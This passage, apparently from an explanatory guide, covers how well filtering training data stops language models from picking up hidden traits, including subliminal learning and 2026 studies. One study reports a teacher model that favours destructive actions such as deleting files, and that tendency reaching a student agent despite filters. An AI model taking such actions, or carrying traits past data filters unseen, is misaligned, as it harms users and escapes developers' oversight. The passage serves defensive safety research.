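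Google DeepMind used language models to grade responses, and the fan-fiction filter searched for text patterns, so none of these filters used a similarity score. The results still matter for similarity filters. Better detection wouldn't have helped, because dropping examples failed even when the researchers had found the ones that caused the trait. If the shop's agents had often been rude to customers who complained, and those replies were deleted, the assistant might still learn its manner from slightly rude replies to other messages. Rewriting the rude replies politely would be safer than deleting them.

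### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the hardest case for any text-based filter. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) sets out a typical procedure. The teacher may write only numbers or symbols, and a filter removes any output that breaks this rule or mentions the trait. A second teacher without the trait writes comparison data in the same way.

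A text-embedding filter with a query set about owls shouldn't find lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for owls, because those lists are no closer in meaning to owls than any other lists of numbers. This is a prediction, since the experiments below test other kinds of filter.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested a language model as the filter. The teacher model tended to choose destructive actions, such as deleting files. The training data consisted of 1,200 records of the teacher's work, which a keyword filter had already cleaned. The language model flagged all five destructive examples that the researchers had planted as a check, but only one of the 1,200 records. Transfer of the trait averaged 35.5% over three runs before this filter and 41.8% after it. Chance plays a large part in these results, so the increase doesn't mean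 the filter made things worse. In one run, transfer rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after that single record was dropped.

Traits can also drift during training without a clear cause. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on data from a teacher with no preference came to name some animals more often and others less often, and that the rates fluctuated most for animals the models already named frequently (the correlation was 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another). A developer who sees a trait fade after filtering should therefore compare the model with one trained on similar data from a teacher without the trait.

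A model's hidden states may contain information that isn't apparent from the text. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) uses a projection computed from a model's last layer to mark the tokens most at risk of carrying a trait. The method is similar to persona vectors. The paper tests it on only 16 traits and two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) changes the training update rather than the data. It compares the updates from several datasets and estimates the direction they share, assuming that the hidden trait is what they have in common. Exaggerating that direction makes the model mention the trait in answers to unrelated questions, so the developer can identify it. The developer can then remove the direction from the update and keep all the examples.
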